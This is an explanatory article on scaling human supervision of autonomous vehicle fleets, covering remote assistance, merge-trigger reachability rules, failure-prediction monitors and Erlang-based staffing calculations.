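# Scalable human supervision of autonomous vehicles: fewer and shorter human interventions

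## What does it mean to supervise many autonomous vehicles with few people?

An autonomous vehicle (AV) is driven by software for at least part of a trip. AVs include private cars with driver-assistance software, as well as robotaxis and trucks with nobody at the wheel. Current software cannot handle every traffic situation that a human driver can, so people called supervisors stay ready to help, either in the driver's seat or in a distant control room. An intervention is any instance of a supervisor taking control of a vehicle or giving it guidance.

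The simplest arrangement is constant supervision, in which one person watches one vehicle for the whole trip, ready to take over. Safety drivers in test fleets work this way. So do Tesla owners who use "Full Self-Driving", which still requires constant human supervision despite its name, as *Remote Back Seat Operators* (Office of US Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026) points out. Constant supervision may make driving safer or less tiring, but it saves no labour, because each hour on the road still takes an hour of someone's attention, whether that person sits in the vehicle or in an office. *Beyond safety drivers* (Hampshire, Bao and colleagues, 2020) calls one remote driver per vehicle the naive way to staff a fleet, because the vehicles are very unlikely to all need help at once. To save labour, one person must look after several vehicles, which means that most vehicles must drive with nobody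 watching most of the time.

### Driving from a distance and advising from a distance

In remote driving, a distant human steers, brakes and accelerates the vehicle in real time, whereas in remote assistance the human answers a question or suggests a path while the software keeps driving. The engineering standard SAE J3016 makes roughly this distinction, and adds that remote assistance is given when the software meets a situation it cannot manage and needs advice to continue the trip.

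Remote assistance can be hard to distinguish from remote driving, for example when an operator draws a path on a screen. *Towards a Joint Understanding of Remote Operation for Vehicles* (Shi, Wolf and colleagues, 2026) proposes a test based on where the human input enters the driving software. The software senses the surroundings, plans a path and a speed, then acts on the steering, throttle and brakes. Human input counts as assistance if it enters at the sensing or planning stage, and as remote driving if it goes straight to the controllers or actuators. The operator's equipment does not determine the category, so someone using a steering wheel and pedals may still be assisting. Suppose a vehicle cannot interpret something on the road ahead, perhaps a shadow, and the operator steers as if to drive over it. The software could treat that input as confirmation that it is safe to cross, then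 drive the crossing itself.

European law makes a similar distinction. Under EU regulation 2022/1426, a "remote intervention operator" may not drive, and the automated system performs the driving task throughout, according to the French Ministry for Transportation's *Automated road transport systems* (2024). American companies mostly describe their practice as assistance. The robotaxi company Waymo told Markey that it has not used remote driving. Some of its US staff could prompt a stopped vehicle to creep forward at 2 mph to clear a traffic lane, but had done so only in training, according to The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026). Tesla, however, told Markey's office that its remote staff can take control and drive at up to 10 mph.

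The labour needed depends most on whether anyone watches the vehicles between problems. Waymo wrote in *Advice, not control* (2026) that its remote staff do not continuously monitor any vehicle. They answer requests from the software, which may use or reject the answer. An operator who notices trouble before the software does can also step in, which Shi and colleagues call proactive assistance. This works only if the operator is already watching that vehicle, and fleets want to reduce the time spent watching. Some watching may still be needed after a request is answered. When an assistant sends a vehicle past something that the software had taken for an obstacle, the software may no longer avoid collisions reliably, so Shi and colleagues hold that the assistant must keep watching until the vehicle is back in conditions it can handle.

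Brettin, Salem and colleagues (2026), in *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability*, describe a typical request for remote help. An AV reaches a construction site that its software cannot cross, a remote operator guides it through and disconnects, and the software resumes driving alone. If the radio link degrades within the site, the operator loses control of a vehicle whose software cannot handle the situation. The vehicle may then fail to reach a minimal risk condition, which is a stable stopped state such as parked at the roadside. Braking hard in a straight line is not always a solution, since some of the same researchers judged it unsafe in earlier simulations of an urban road with a vehicle following behind. Brettin and colleagues conclude that the vehicle's own ability to stop safely, rather than the quality of the network, should determine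 where it may use remote help.

### Two goals and their product

*Cooperation for Scalable Supervision of Autonomy in Mixed Traffic* (Hickert, Li and Wu, 2021; published in *IEEE Transactions on Robotics* in 2023) formalizes the problem. The three MIT researchers ask whether safety-critical work needs one human per machine at all times. They want scalable supervision to reduce the number of necessary human interventions and shorten the unavoidable ones. Their supervisors are remote drivers who take control of an AV while it merges onto a highway and keep control until the merge is over.

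Human time is the product of the two quantities:

$$\text{human time per vehicle-hour} = \text{interventions per hour} \times \text{handling time}$$

Handling time is how long one intervention occupies a supervisor, from assignment to release. A vehicle that needs two interventions an hour, at 30 seconds each, takes one minute of a supervisor's time per hour, so one supervisor can serve at most 60 such vehicles.

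| Interventions per vehicle-hour | Handling time | Human time per vehicle-hour | Most vehicles per supervisor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 30 seconds | 1 minute | 60 |
| 1 | 30 seconds | 30 seconds | 120 |
| 2 | 15 seconds | 30 seconds | 120 |
| 1 | 15 seconds | 15 seconds | 240 |
| 2 | 10 minutes | 20 minutes | 3 |

Halving either factor doubles the number of vehicles, and halving both quadruples it. The last column gives the maximum, which is reachable only if calls arrive one after another with no gaps or overlaps. Real calls overlap, so a fleet needs some spare people.

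Hickert and colleagues also propose vehicles per supervisor as the measure of scalability. In their rough example, a human supervises every highway merge, dangerous or not. A trip of 15 miles at 50 mph lasts 18 minutes. With one merge per trip and 60 seconds of a supervisor's time per merge, each vehicle needs a human for one minute in 18, so one person could cover 18 vehicles. Only about a third of US driving happens on highways, which raises the figure for vehicles in general to around 54. (The paper gives 52 in one sentence and 66 in another.) These numbers cover only merging and, like the table, assume perfectly spaced calls.

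One person can supervise many vehicles even when interventions are long, provided they are rare enough. Hampshire and colleagues assumed ten minutes of human time per problem, the same as the worst row of the table, but only one problem per 11,000 miles. At an average of, say, 30 mph, that is one call in about 370 hours, which gives a ceiling of about 2,200 vehicles per person. The assumed rate was the lowest that any company had reported for its test cars in California, and it counted disengagements, occasions when the self-driving mode switched off. A driverless car might well request advice far more often than that.

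The first factor, how often remote staff intervene, is not publicly known for working fleets. All seven companies that Markey's office questioned in 2026 refused to disclose it. Staffing ratios are a poor substitute because they can include parked vehicles and agents waiting for a call. Waymo, for example, had about 70 agents on duty for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles in February 2026.

### Air traffic control and fan-out

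Air traffic controllers have used the same calculation for years. *Traffic Management Model for Determining Sector Capacity* (2014), a presentation from ICAO, the UN's civil aviation agency, describes a simple version. In its example, 20 flights spend a total of 120 minutes in one controller's sector, an average of 360 seconds each. Human-factors experts at the US Department of Transportation put the controller's interaction with each flight at 36 seconds. Dividing 360 by 36 gives a capacity of ten aircraft, which local staff then adjust for factors such as terrain and climbing traffic. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) later replaced its own table of average flight times with a method based on workload, presumably because one average interaction time was too crude for sectors that differ so much. The FAA's *Method for Calculating Monitor Alert Parameters* ties the change to a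 2019 revision of the agency's rules.

Roboticists arrived at the same division from another direction. In 2003 Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, defined fan-out as an estimate of how many robots one person can operate at once. It depends on neglect time (NT), which is how long a robot can go without attention before its performance drops below an acceptable level, and on interaction time (IT), which is roughly how long a person needs to set it going again:

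$$\text{fan-out} = \frac{NT + IT}{IT}$$

The vehicle with two 30-second interventions an hour runs alone for 29.5 minutes, then takes half a minute of attention. Dividing the full 30-minute cycle by 0.5 again gives a fan-out of 60. An ordinary car has a neglect time close to zero, so its fan-out is close to one.

A year later, Olsen and Wood tested the idea in *Fan-out* with simulated robots that searched mazes. They replaced neglect time with activity time, the period in which a robot makes progress after a command, whether or not anyone is watching it, so fan-out became activity time divided by interaction time. Groups of eight people raced for cash prizes, each with 18 robots available. On average, a person kept 1.46 robots active when the robots stopped at obstacles, 2.94 when they bounced off obstacles, and 5.11 when they planned a route around them. In a less cluttered maze, the average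 for the route-planning robots rose to 9.09. The interface was the same throughout, and the calculated interaction effort hardly changed, as the equation predicts.

Olsen and Wood first tried to measure neglect time without a user, by timing how long a robot ran before it got stuck. This consistently gave times that were too long, because real users stepped in earlier when they saw a dead end coming or did not trust the robot to sort out a small problem. Similarly, a vehicle that could safely drive alone for an hour doesn't save its supervisor time if the supervisor keeps checking on it. Fan-out also fell from 4.44 to 1.62 as the bouncing robots went from speed 3 to speed 15, since a faster robot meets its next obstacle sooner.

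Entering commands turned out to be a minor part of interaction time. The person must first pick out which robot needs attention, recover the context and work out a solution. Olsen and Wood expected the first two steps to take longer as the number of robots grew, which would make the ceilings in the table above too high for a supervisor with many vehicles. Improving one of the two factors can also worsen the other. Olsen and Goodrich imagine a robot that runs for a long time on instructions written in formal logic, but the instructions take so long to write that the operator ends up with less free time than before. Similarly, if vehicle software handled all the quick, easy questions and left only the slow ones, the number of calls would fall faster than the human time spent on them.

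### Why driving is harder

A neglected maze robot stops and waits. Olsen and Wood note that their robots never crashed, although real ones do. A car that stops on a highway to wait for a supervisor creates a new danger for whoever is behind it.

Hickert and colleagues compare driving with two kinds of operation that are easier to supervise. Ground robots operate at the scale of metres, but slower responses and more failures are acceptable. Aircraft and ships must be extremely reliable, but they operate over tens of kilometres, which gives controllers more time, and airliners also have pilots on board. Cars must be extremely reliable at the scale of metres, among human drivers whom no control centre coordinates. A successful merge can depend on one driver reading another's intentions or on a wave of the hand. If every vehicle were automated, the vehicles might be able to coordinate the merge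 themselves.

Getting a person involved also takes time. Hickert and colleagues allow 5 to 8 seconds for a human to take control safely, based on earlier research in at least one setting. A car travelling at 65 mph covers roughly 145 to 230 metres in that time. Hampshire and colleagues recount that when an Uber test vehicle killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, its sensors first registered her about 6 seconds before impact. If the car had called a remote driver at that instant, the driver would have spent most or all of those 6 seconds getting ready.

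Hampshire and colleagues conclude that asking one remote human to step in is not viable for sudden events, and they doubt that better software will solve the problem. Sudden events already made up 53.5 percent of the disengagements that GM's Cruise reported for 2018, and they expect other disengagements to become rarer as the technology improves. They propose having several people respond in advance to simulations of what might happen next, so that the vehicle already has human responses when it needs one. Hickert and colleagues consider only dangers that a vehicle can anticipate, such as a merge, a construction zone or a school zone, where a trigger (the rule that decides when to call a human) can leave enough time to respond. *Exploring new methods for increasing safety and reliability of autonomous vehicles*, a 2023 MIT News article, described remote supervision of high-speed driving as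 hypothetical.

### What "safe" means here

Hickert and colleagues define sufficient safety as human-level safety, the level that capable and attentive human drivers provide, which does not rule out every crash. Their method calculates how many people a fleet needs so that such a human is available when the trigger fires. Human-level safety is a high bar, since US motor vehicles travel about a hundred million miles for each fatal crash, according to MIT News.

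Coverage is the share of needed interventions for which a supervisor is immediately available (Hickert and colleagues call this reliability). At 99.9 percent coverage, one request in a thousand arrives when every supervisor is busy. The vehicle that sent it will not necessarily crash, because the trigger is cautious and many of the conflicts it flags would not have led to a crash.

A vehicle can also crash when it does get a supervisor. Coverage measures whether a person was free, on the assumption that someone who joined seconds ago, with only a video feed, drives as well as someone who has been in the seat all along. It also leaves out unforeseen dangers. In a case that the US National Transportation Safety Board investigated in 2026, a Waymo vehicle illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended. A remote agent was available but had answered the vehicle's query incorrectly.

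## How can a vehicle tell when it needs a human?

For highway merges, Hickert and colleagues base the decision on whether a collision is physically possible. An AV coming down a ramp can hit a highway vehicle at the merge point only if both could get there within the next few seconds. Until then the AV needs no supervision, so their trigger keeps checking and calls a supervisor as soon as a collision becomes possible.

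### The reachability rule

The check uses the reachable distance, which is the farthest a vehicle could travel within a set time at maximum acceleration:

$$d = vt + \tfrac{1}{2}at^2$$

Here $v$ is the vehicle's current speed, $a$ is its maximum acceleration and $t$ is the horizon, the number of seconds ahead over which the trigger checks for a possible conflict. The procedure is:

1. Calculate the AV's reachable distance and compare it with the AV's distance from the merge point.
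2. Do the same for each vehicle approaching on the highway.
3. Call a supervisor if the AV and at least one highway vehicle could both reach the merge point within the horizon.
4. Otherwise, repeat the check with fresh positions and speeds until the AV has merged.

With a maximum acceleration of 1.5 m/s² and a 5-second horizon, a highway car at 30 m/s (67 mph) has a reachable distance of 30 × 5 + ½ × 1.5 × 5², or about 169 metres. For an AV at 20 m/s, the distance is about 119 metres. With an 8-second horizon, the distances grow to 288 and 208 metres.

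Suppose the AV is 110 metres from the merge point and travels at a constant 20 m/s, so it will arrive in 5.5 seconds. The nearest highway car travels at a constant 30 m/s. The table shows when the trigger calls a supervisor, depending on how far that car is from the merge point.

| Nearest highway car | 5-second horizon | 8-second horizon |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | No call | No call |
| 400 metres away | No call | 3.7 seconds from now |
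| 250 metres away | 2.7 seconds from now | 1.3 seconds ago |
| 120 metres away | 0.4 seconds ago | 4.9 seconds ago |

On an empty highway, the AV merges alone with either horizon. The car at 120 metres will pass the merge point only 1.5 seconds before the AV arrives, so this merge needs care, and the AV calls a supervisor with either horizon. The car at 400 metres will still be 235 metres short of the merge point when the AV arrives. Most drivers would find this merge easy, and the AV does it alone with the 5-second horizon but calls a supervisor with the 8-second horizon.

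At full acceleration, the AV could reach the merge point in 4.7 seconds and the car at 250 metres could reach it in 7.1 seconds. The earliest they could collide there is therefore in 7.1 seconds, which is inside the 8-second horizon but outside the 5-second one.

The rule reduces the number of interventions by skipping them for merges in which no highway vehicle can interfere. It also shortens the remaining interventions, because the supervisor starts work when a handover is due rather than when the AV enters the ramp.

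*A Data-Informed Analysis of Scalable Supervision for Safety in Autonomous Vehicle Fleets* (Hickert, Yan and Wu, 2024) estimated how much the trigger reduces supervision by simulating one weekday's traffic on the interstates of three Californian counties, with a 5-second horizon. With AVs making up a quarter of the traffic and not communicating with each other, supervising every merge in San Bernardino County would have kept 15 people busy on average, and the trigger cut this to 5.7. The average fell from 12 to 7.2 in Orange County but only from 10 to 8.1 in Los Angeles County, probably because a busy highway nearly always has some car within reach of the merge point.

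### The cost of a longer horizon

The horizon must give a supervisor enough time to take control. The 2021 paper allowed 5 to 8 seconds. Hickert and colleagues used 5 seconds in their 2024 simulation, citing a review of 129 studies in which more than 80 percent of 520 average takeover times were under 5 seconds. Some people took longer than these averages. They also cite Cruise, whose staff answered 98 percent of remote assistance requests in San Francisco within 3 seconds, though that time doesn't include taking control of a moving car.

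A longer horizon gives the supervisor more warning but produces more calls. For vehicles at random positions on a ring road of length $c$, Hickert and colleagues derive an upper limit on the chance that at least one of them could reach a given merge point:

$$P \le \frac{d_1 + d_2 + \dots + d_R}{c}$$

The numerator is the sum of the reachable distances of all $R$ vehicles on the ring. With 20 cars at 30 m/s on a 10-kilometre ring, the limit is 34 percent for a 5-second horizon and 58 percent for 8 seconds.

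That is the chance at a single instant, but a merge takes several seconds, and more cars come within reach during that time. At the speeds in the example, a 5-second horizon triggers a call if any highway car is due at the merge point within about 6 seconds before or after the AV. An 8-second horizon widens that margin to about 10 seconds. If the 20 cars are randomly spaced, the AV calls a supervisor in about half of its merges with the 5-second horizon and in 70 percent with the 8-second one. With 100 cars on the same 10 kilometres, it calls in 97 percent of merges even with the 5-second horizon. The rule therefore avoids many interventions on quiet roads but very few in steady traffic, unless the vehicles can share their planned paths to shrink the zones that the trigger must treat as reachable.

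Calls also last longer. In the table, the 8-second horizon brings in the supervisor 4 to 4.5 seconds earlier for the same merge. That would add around 15 percent to an intervention that otherwise takes 30 seconds.

The horizon guarantees warning before a collision, but not before the merge. In the example of the car at 250 metres, the 5-second horizon triggers a call only 2.8 seconds before the AV reaches the merge point. A supervisor who needs 5 seconds to take over gets control after the AV has joined the highway, with the car about 60 metres behind and closing at 10 m/s. The supervisor can still prevent a crash by speeding up, but the AV has already merged without human help. Hickert and colleagues argue that supervisors will usually have considerably more than 5 seconds, since vehicles rarely accelerate as hard as the formula assumes. In this example, though, the car reaches the merge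 point 5.6 seconds after the call, only 0.6 seconds beyond the horizon.

### What the rule takes for granted

The rule covers collisions at a merge point marked in advance. The 2024 paper notes that it also assumes the AV can already do things like keep to its lane. A tyre on the ramp or a failing sensor would not produce a call unless a highway vehicle was within reach. The formula also needs correct vehicle positions. If the AV's sensors miss the highway car, the trigger fails when the driving software is also most likely to fail.

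Hickert and colleagues call their method fully conservative because no vehicle can travel farther than its reachable distance. This is true only if the maximum acceleration is correct. They took this value from a standard model of human driving and suggest that fleets could set a practical limit from real data. A car accelerating at 4 m/s² from 30 m/s would cover 200 metres in 5 seconds, well beyond the 169 metres in the example.

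They also model the highway as a single lane. They argue that lane changes do not break the guarantee, because moving sideways can only reduce how far a vehicle gets along the road. But this works only if the trigger counts vehicles in every lane. In the 2024 simulation, it counts only those in the lane the AV is joining, so a car travelling at 30 m/s that moves into that lane 60 metres before the merge point gives 2 seconds of warning.

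### Calling when the software is unsure

Other triggers try to detect when the driving software is in difficulty, so they don't need a list of dangerous places. They can fail to call a human when the vehicle needs one (a missed call) or call when it doesn't (a false alarm). Making a trigger more sensitive generally means fewer missed calls but more false alarms.

One common approach is to measure the software's uncertainty. For example, engineers can train several neural networks on different samples of the same driving data and compare their outputs. If the outputs conflict, the situation is probably unlike most of the networks' training data, and the vehicle requests human help.

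An uncertainty monitor can fail to respond when a warning is too brief. *AutoAgent0* (2026) describes a simulated vehicle whose monitor intervened only if a warning lasted for three consecutive updates. This rule prevents false alarms from momentary flickers, but when the vehicle approached a pedestrian in its lane, the warning did not last long enough and the vehicle hit the pedestrian. In another scene, with animals crossing the road, the same monitor did not trigger at all. These scenes illustrate how a monitor can miss the need for help, but they come from a paper promoting a rival method, so they don't show how often this happens.

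The software can also be uncertain when nothing is wrong. Hoque, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Fleet-DAgger*, encountered this with robot arms that pushed blocks around a table under remote human supervision. Often several pushes were equally good, and the humans picked one arbitrarily. A robot that had learned from the humans' choices was unsure which push to make, though any would have worked. A car that could pass a parked truck safely on either side might call for help for the same reason.

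### Learning from past failures

A more direct approach is to train a separate model to predict failures. In *Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving* (2018), a neural network learned to predict when a driving model would get its speed or steering badly wrong, and alerted the human driver up to 2 seconds ahead, which is far too short for a remote supervisor. The Technical University of Munich (TUM) and BMW later extended the warning to 7 seconds, using about 2,500 situations in which test drivers had intervened. TUM's *New early warning system for self-driving cars* (2021) reports an accuracy of over 85 percent.

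An accuracy figure is hard to interpret without a separate false-alarm rate. An hour of driving contains about 514 seven-second periods, nearly all uneventful. If the predictor wrongly flagged 15 percent of those, it would produce about 77 false alarms an hour.

Rare dangers cause the same problem for simpler triggers. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) includes a test on 100 difficult cases, nine of them unsafe. A monitor that raised the alarm whenever the vehicle was less than 2 seconds behind the one in front caught four of the nine but also flagged 33 of the 91 safe cases, so only about one alarm in nine was correct. Even when human judges flagged cases by checking whether the software's stated reasoning matched its planned path, only 27 percent of the flagged cases were unsafe.

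Developers often train driving software with a penalty for planning a path that overlaps another road user. To predict collisions, Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, trained a small network to predict whether a plan would incur this penalty. The network uses the software's internal data and the predicted positions of nearby road users. They tested it with four driving systems on recordings of real traffic. When they set it to catch half of the collisions, between 46.5 and 63.1 percent of its alarms were correct, depending on the system. It separated safe plans from dangerous ones better than the disagreement between several networks did.

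In simulated emergencies, 95 percent of the alarms were correct at the same setting. But about half of those test cases ended in a collision, so a monitor that flagged every case would have been right about half the time. The alarms made the vehicle brake rather than call a person, which cut one system's collision rate from 63.9 to 23.7 percent. Braking makes sense when a warning comes too late for a human to respond, but a monitor that misses half of all collisions would be far from adequate for calling supervisors. Coverage would not reveal the missed collisions, because it leaves out calls that the vehicle never makes.

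A monitor may be able to predict a planner's failures without reading the planner's internal data. In *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving*, Advani, Hogale and Kumar (2026) tested monitors that predict when a planned path will differ by more than 2 metres on average from the path actually driven. They scored each monitor by how often it ranked a randomly chosen failure as riskier than a randomly chosen success, so guessing would score 0.5. A monitor that read the planner's internal data scored 0.868. One that used only the vehicle's motion, its driving command and the planned path scored 0.924, and adding the internal data gave no clear improvement. Part of this advantage could be circular, because the researchers calculated the error from the same planned path that the second monitor used. They therefore repeated the test with other kinds of failure, such as touching the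 road boundary, and the internal data still added nothing measurable. If this holds for other systems, a remote-supervision company could build a trigger for human help without access to the carmaker's neural networks.

### Learning from human takeovers

Collisions are rare, so researchers also use the moments when drivers take over from driver-assistance systems. For *BATON*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) collected 1,793 takeovers from everyday driving with systems that steer or control speed while the driver watches the road. Their models used 5 seconds of data to predict whether the driver would take over in the next 3 seconds. When allowed one false alarm per hour, the best model predicted 28 percent of takeovers.

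Most of this success came from the driver's own pedal and steering inputs. When the researchers hid those inputs and ended each recording at least a second before the driver acted, no model caught more than 2 percent. This second test is closer to the case of a robotaxi, which has no driver whose inputs it could use. But it probably makes the task look harder than it is, because people also take over when nothing is wrong, for instance to make a turn that the system cannot make. A trigger for a robotaxi would not need to predict those takeovers.

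The vehicle in the previous section needs two 30-second interventions an hour, so one person can supervise at most 60 such vehicles. If each vehicle also raised one 30-second false alarm an hour, the maximum would fall to 40.

Wang and colleagues also tested a predictor already in drivers' cars, the driver-assistance system Openpilot, which estimates the probability of its own disengagement. Its estimates scored 0.293, compared with 0.122 for guessing and 0.771 for the researchers' own model when given the driver's inputs. The comparison covered only five test routes.

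The recorded time of a takeover can also mislead. Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, examined 6,206 takeovers, excluding those in which the driver only wanted to turn, change lanes or stop at a red light. In 65.6 percent of the takeovers where the driver braked or steered, the driver began doing so before the system switched off. A predictor that warns just before the switch-off may therefore only be detecting a driver who has already noticed the problem.

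Wang and Zhou's data suggest a trigger for one danger, closing in on the vehicle ahead. The researchers measured how fast the gap was closing relative to its size and compared this with what a model of human braking would have produced over the same second. A takeover was more likely to follow when the system let the gap close faster than it would have under the model. Like the reachability rule, this trigger works only for a type of conflict that the designers have specified.

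### Choosing which vehicle to help

Some triggers compare vehicles with each other instead of judging each one alone. Swamy, Reddy and colleagues (2019), in *Scaled Autonomy*, wanted to help an operator who could see every robot in a fleet but could not keep track of them all. They first had the operator manage four robots and recorded which one the operator chose to control at each moment. From these choices, a neural network learned to give each robot a score $\phi$ for how useful it would be to take control of it. The method assumes that the operator chooses robot $i$ with probability

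$$P(i) = \frac{e^{\phi_i}}{\sum_j e^{\phi_j}}$$

If one robot scores 2 and three others score 0, the operator picks the first 71 percent of the time. The software then scored 12 robots at once and repeatedly switched the operator to the highest-scoring one.

Swamy and colleagues compared this model with a simpler one that assumed any robot the operator had not chosen did not need help. That assumption is often wrong, because an operator may neglect a robot in trouble to help one in worse trouble. In simulations with an artificial operator, the comparative model matched the operator's true first choice 79 percent of the time and the simpler model 32 percent. Twelve people then guided robots through a video-game course with hazards, and the robots performed significantly better when the software chose which one to control than when people chose for themselves. In a pilot version, the software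 only highlighted the suggested robot, which tended to confuse people.

This makes better use of an operator's attention but does not reduce the time spent on interventions. One robot always has the highest score, even if none needs help, so the operator is never idle. Hickert and colleagues contrast this with their own goal of keeping the supervisor's active time as short as possible.

*Fleet-DAgger* gives each robot a priority score and assigns free supervisors to the robots with the highest scores. A robot with a score of zero receives no help, even if a supervisor is free. Supervisors stay with a robot for a minimum time, which prevents constant switching. In the version that Hoque and colleagues favour, the score depends first on whether a robot has already failed and needs a reset, then on how uncertain it is, then on how likely it is to fail. At the start of training, this version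 ignores failed robots so that supervisors can spend their time demonstrating the task.

Researchers measured a robot fleet's total reward for completed tasks relative to the human time spent helping. With 100 simulated robots and 10 simulated supervisors, their method scored up to 8.8 times as high as the alternatives. Some of the gain came because the robots improved with each demonstration and later asked for less help. The simulated supervisors were programs that could switch between robots instantly and understand each situation at once. With four real robot arms and two people, the advantage was small.

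Ranking is most useful when the robots at the bottom of the list can wait for a supervisor, as a vehicle parked at the roadside can. Two AVs approaching busy merge points at the same moment cannot wait, so Hickert and colleagues do not rank merges.

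## How many supervisors does a fleet need?

Suppose the AVs in one region call a supervisor 400 times an hour and each call takes 30 seconds. That is 200 minutes of work an hour, enough to occupy 3.33 people, but four supervisors would be too few because the calls come at irregular times. Sometimes five or six arrive within the same half minute, and an AV approaching a merge point cannot wait while a supervisor finishes with another vehicle. With four supervisors, all of them would be busy for about one call in four.

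The load of 3.33 is the number of calls per hour multiplied by the mean handling time in hours. It equals the average number of supervisors who would be busy at once if no call had to wait.

Hickert and colleagues give the example of 10,000 vehicles an hour joining a highway network. If 10 percent of them are AVs, and each AV has a 40 percent chance of finding a highway vehicle within reach of its merge point, 400 merges an hour need a supervisor. It doesn't matter whether the calls come from 10 busy ramps or 100 quiet ones, because they all go to the same team.

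### The loss formula

Hickert and colleagues use a formula from telephone engineering to find the share of calls that go unanswered. The Danish mathematician Agner Krarup Erlang derived it in 1917 for exchanges with a limited number of lines, according to TU Berlin's *M/M/c, M/M/1/K, and Erlang Models*. A caller who found every line busy was not connected and did not wait. In the highway version, Theorem 1 of the 2021 paper, supervisors take the place of lines, and an AV that finds them all busy merges without a supervisor.

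Calls arrive independently of each other at an average rate of $\lambda$ per hour. Each of the $k$ supervisors could complete $\mu$ calls per hour by working without a break (120 in the example). Virtamo, in *Loss system*, a set of lecture notes, derives the formula in steps like these:

1. Let $p_j$ be the share of time during which exactly $j$ supervisors are busy.
2. The number of busy supervisors rises from $j-1$ to $j$ when a call arrives, which happens $\lambda p_{j-1}$ times an hour. It falls from $j$ to $j-1$ when one of the $j$ busy supervisors finishes, which happens $j\mu p_j$ times an hour.
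3. In the long run, the number must rise from $j-1$ to $j$ as often as it falls back, so $\lambda p_{j-1} = j\mu p_j$. With $a = \lambda/\mu$ for the load, this becomes $p_j = \frac{a}{j}\,p_{j-1}$.
4. Applying this repeatedly, starting from zero busy supervisors, gives $p_j = \frac{a^j}{j!}\,p_0$.
5. The shares for all values of $j$ from 0 to $k$ must add up to 1, which determines $p_0$.

The share of time when all $k$ supervisors are busy is therefore

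$$P_k = \frac{a^k/k!}{\sum_{i=0}^{k} a^i/i!}$$

Because calls arrive at random moments, this is also the share of calls that find everyone busy. Coverage is $1 - P_k$.

For a load of 3.33 and four supervisors, the terms in the denominator are 1, 3.33, 5.56, 6.17 and 5.14, which add up to 21.2. The last term is 24 percent of that sum, so 24 percent of calls go unanswered, even though each supervisor is idle more than a third of the time.

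| Supervisors | Coverage | Average time between unanswered calls |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 75.7% | 37 seconds |
| 9 | 99.50% | 30 minutes |
| 11 | 99.95% | 5 hours |
| 13 | 99.996% | 70 hours |
| 16 | 99.99996% | 9 months |

Coverage of 99.9 percent takes 11 supervisors, because ten would reach only 99.83 percent. Very high coverage takes only a few more people. Thirteen reach 99.99 percent, and 16 exceed 99.9999 percent, the highest level that Hickert and colleagues consider.

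Eleven supervisors would be on duty at a time. Keeping that many on duty day and night would take about 46 full-time employees at 40 hours a week, although a real fleet would need fewer supervisors at night.

The formula also shows how much overlapping calls reduce the number of AVs per supervisor. If each AV makes one merge in an 18-minute trip, as in Hickert and colleagues' rough example, 1,000 AV merges an hour correspond to about 300 AVs on the road at once. One supervisor could serve 90 of them if calls were perfectly spaced, but with 11 supervisors the ratio is 27 AVs per supervisor.

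### Fewer calls or shorter calls

Halving either the number of calls, to 200 an hour, or the handling time, to 15 seconds, halves the load to 1.67. Either change reduces the number of supervisors the region needs for 99.9 percent coverage from 11 to eight. Making both changes cuts the load by three quarters and the team to six. The team shrinks less than the load because a smaller team needs proportionally more spare people.

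Halving the number of calls has the same effect on coverage as halving their length, because the formula uses only the product of the two. Reducing the number of calls is safer, though, because AVs are left without help less often. With eight supervisors, 400 calls of 15 seconds leave an AV without help about every 9 hours, compared with about every 18 hours for 200 calls of 30 seconds.

Both quantities are uncertain. Hickert and colleagues estimate that supervising a merge takes 15 to 60 seconds, including the time to understand the situation and take control. At 400 calls an hour, the number of supervisors needed ranges from 8 to 16 because of that uncertainty alone.

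The estimated number of calls may also be too low, because Theorem 1 uses the chance of a conflict at a single instant rather than over the whole merge. If counting the whole merge raised the number of calls by half, roughly as in the earlier ring-road example, the region would have about 600 calls an hour and need 14 supervisors.

### Why large teams are more efficient

Two regions with 400 calls an hour each need 22 supervisors in total if each region has its own team. A single team serving both needs only 16, because the two regions rarely have their busiest moments at the same time. Pooling all 22 supervisors would leave only about 1.5 calls in a million unanswered, compared with 500 in a million for two separate teams.

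| Regions served by one team | Load | Supervisors for 99.9% coverage | Share of time busy | AVs per supervisor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 3.33 | 11 | 30% | 27 |
| 2 | 6.67 | 16 | 42% | 38 |
| 10 | 33.3 | 52 | 64% | 58 |

Serving ten times as many calls takes less than five times as many people. The random variation in the number of simultaneous calls grows only with the square root of the load, so the number of spare supervisors needed grows much more slowly than the load. Erlang published a staffing rule of this form, which sets the number of staff at the load plus a multiple of its square root. According to Technion's *Erlang B/C/A in the QED Regime* (2002), he wrote that his company had long used the formula "without any absolute satisfactory statement of reasons".

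Very large teams need few spare staff relative to their load. Virtamo calculates that 99 percent coverage requires 8 servers for a load of 3, 117 for a load of 100, and 1,029 for a load of 1,000.

Large teams are more vulnerable to bad forecasts, however, because they have less slack. If the load is 10 percent higher than expected, the share of unanswered calls rises from 0.8 to 1.3 percent for the team of eight, but from 1 to 3.9 percent for the team of 117. Virtamo therefore advises planners to estimate the load more carefully for larger systems.

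Pooling also requires that any supervisor can take any call. Hickert and colleagues found that pooling also reduced the supervision requirement in simulated traffic across three Californian counties. They chose neighbouring counties partly because the supervisors would face similar laws, driving habits and connection delays. A team covering several countries might need separate groups for different licences or languages, which would reduce the benefit of pooling.

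### Are the formula's assumptions realistic?

Hickert and colleagues state in both papers that $\lambda$ must be smaller than $\mu$, so calls must arrive more slowly than one supervisor could handle them. Their example breaks this condition, since 400 calls arrive an hour and each supervisor can handle 120. The condition would also restrict the formula to loads below 1, for which six supervisors are enough for 99.9 percent coverage, yet the 2021 paper plots results for a team of 45.

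The load, $\lambda/\mu$, does not have to be smaller than 1 in the loss formula. MIT's *Case 4*, part of a textbook on urban operations research, states that this ratio "is not restricted as to magnitude". Unanswered calls leave the system, so no backlog can build up, and the long-run shares exist at any load. Only when calls wait is there a limit, and then the load must be smaller than the number of supervisors.

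The 2024 paper also defines $\mu$ as the average time per task, which is the inverse of a service rate. This is presumably a notation error, because under that definition the example's load would be about 0.004 instead of 3.33.

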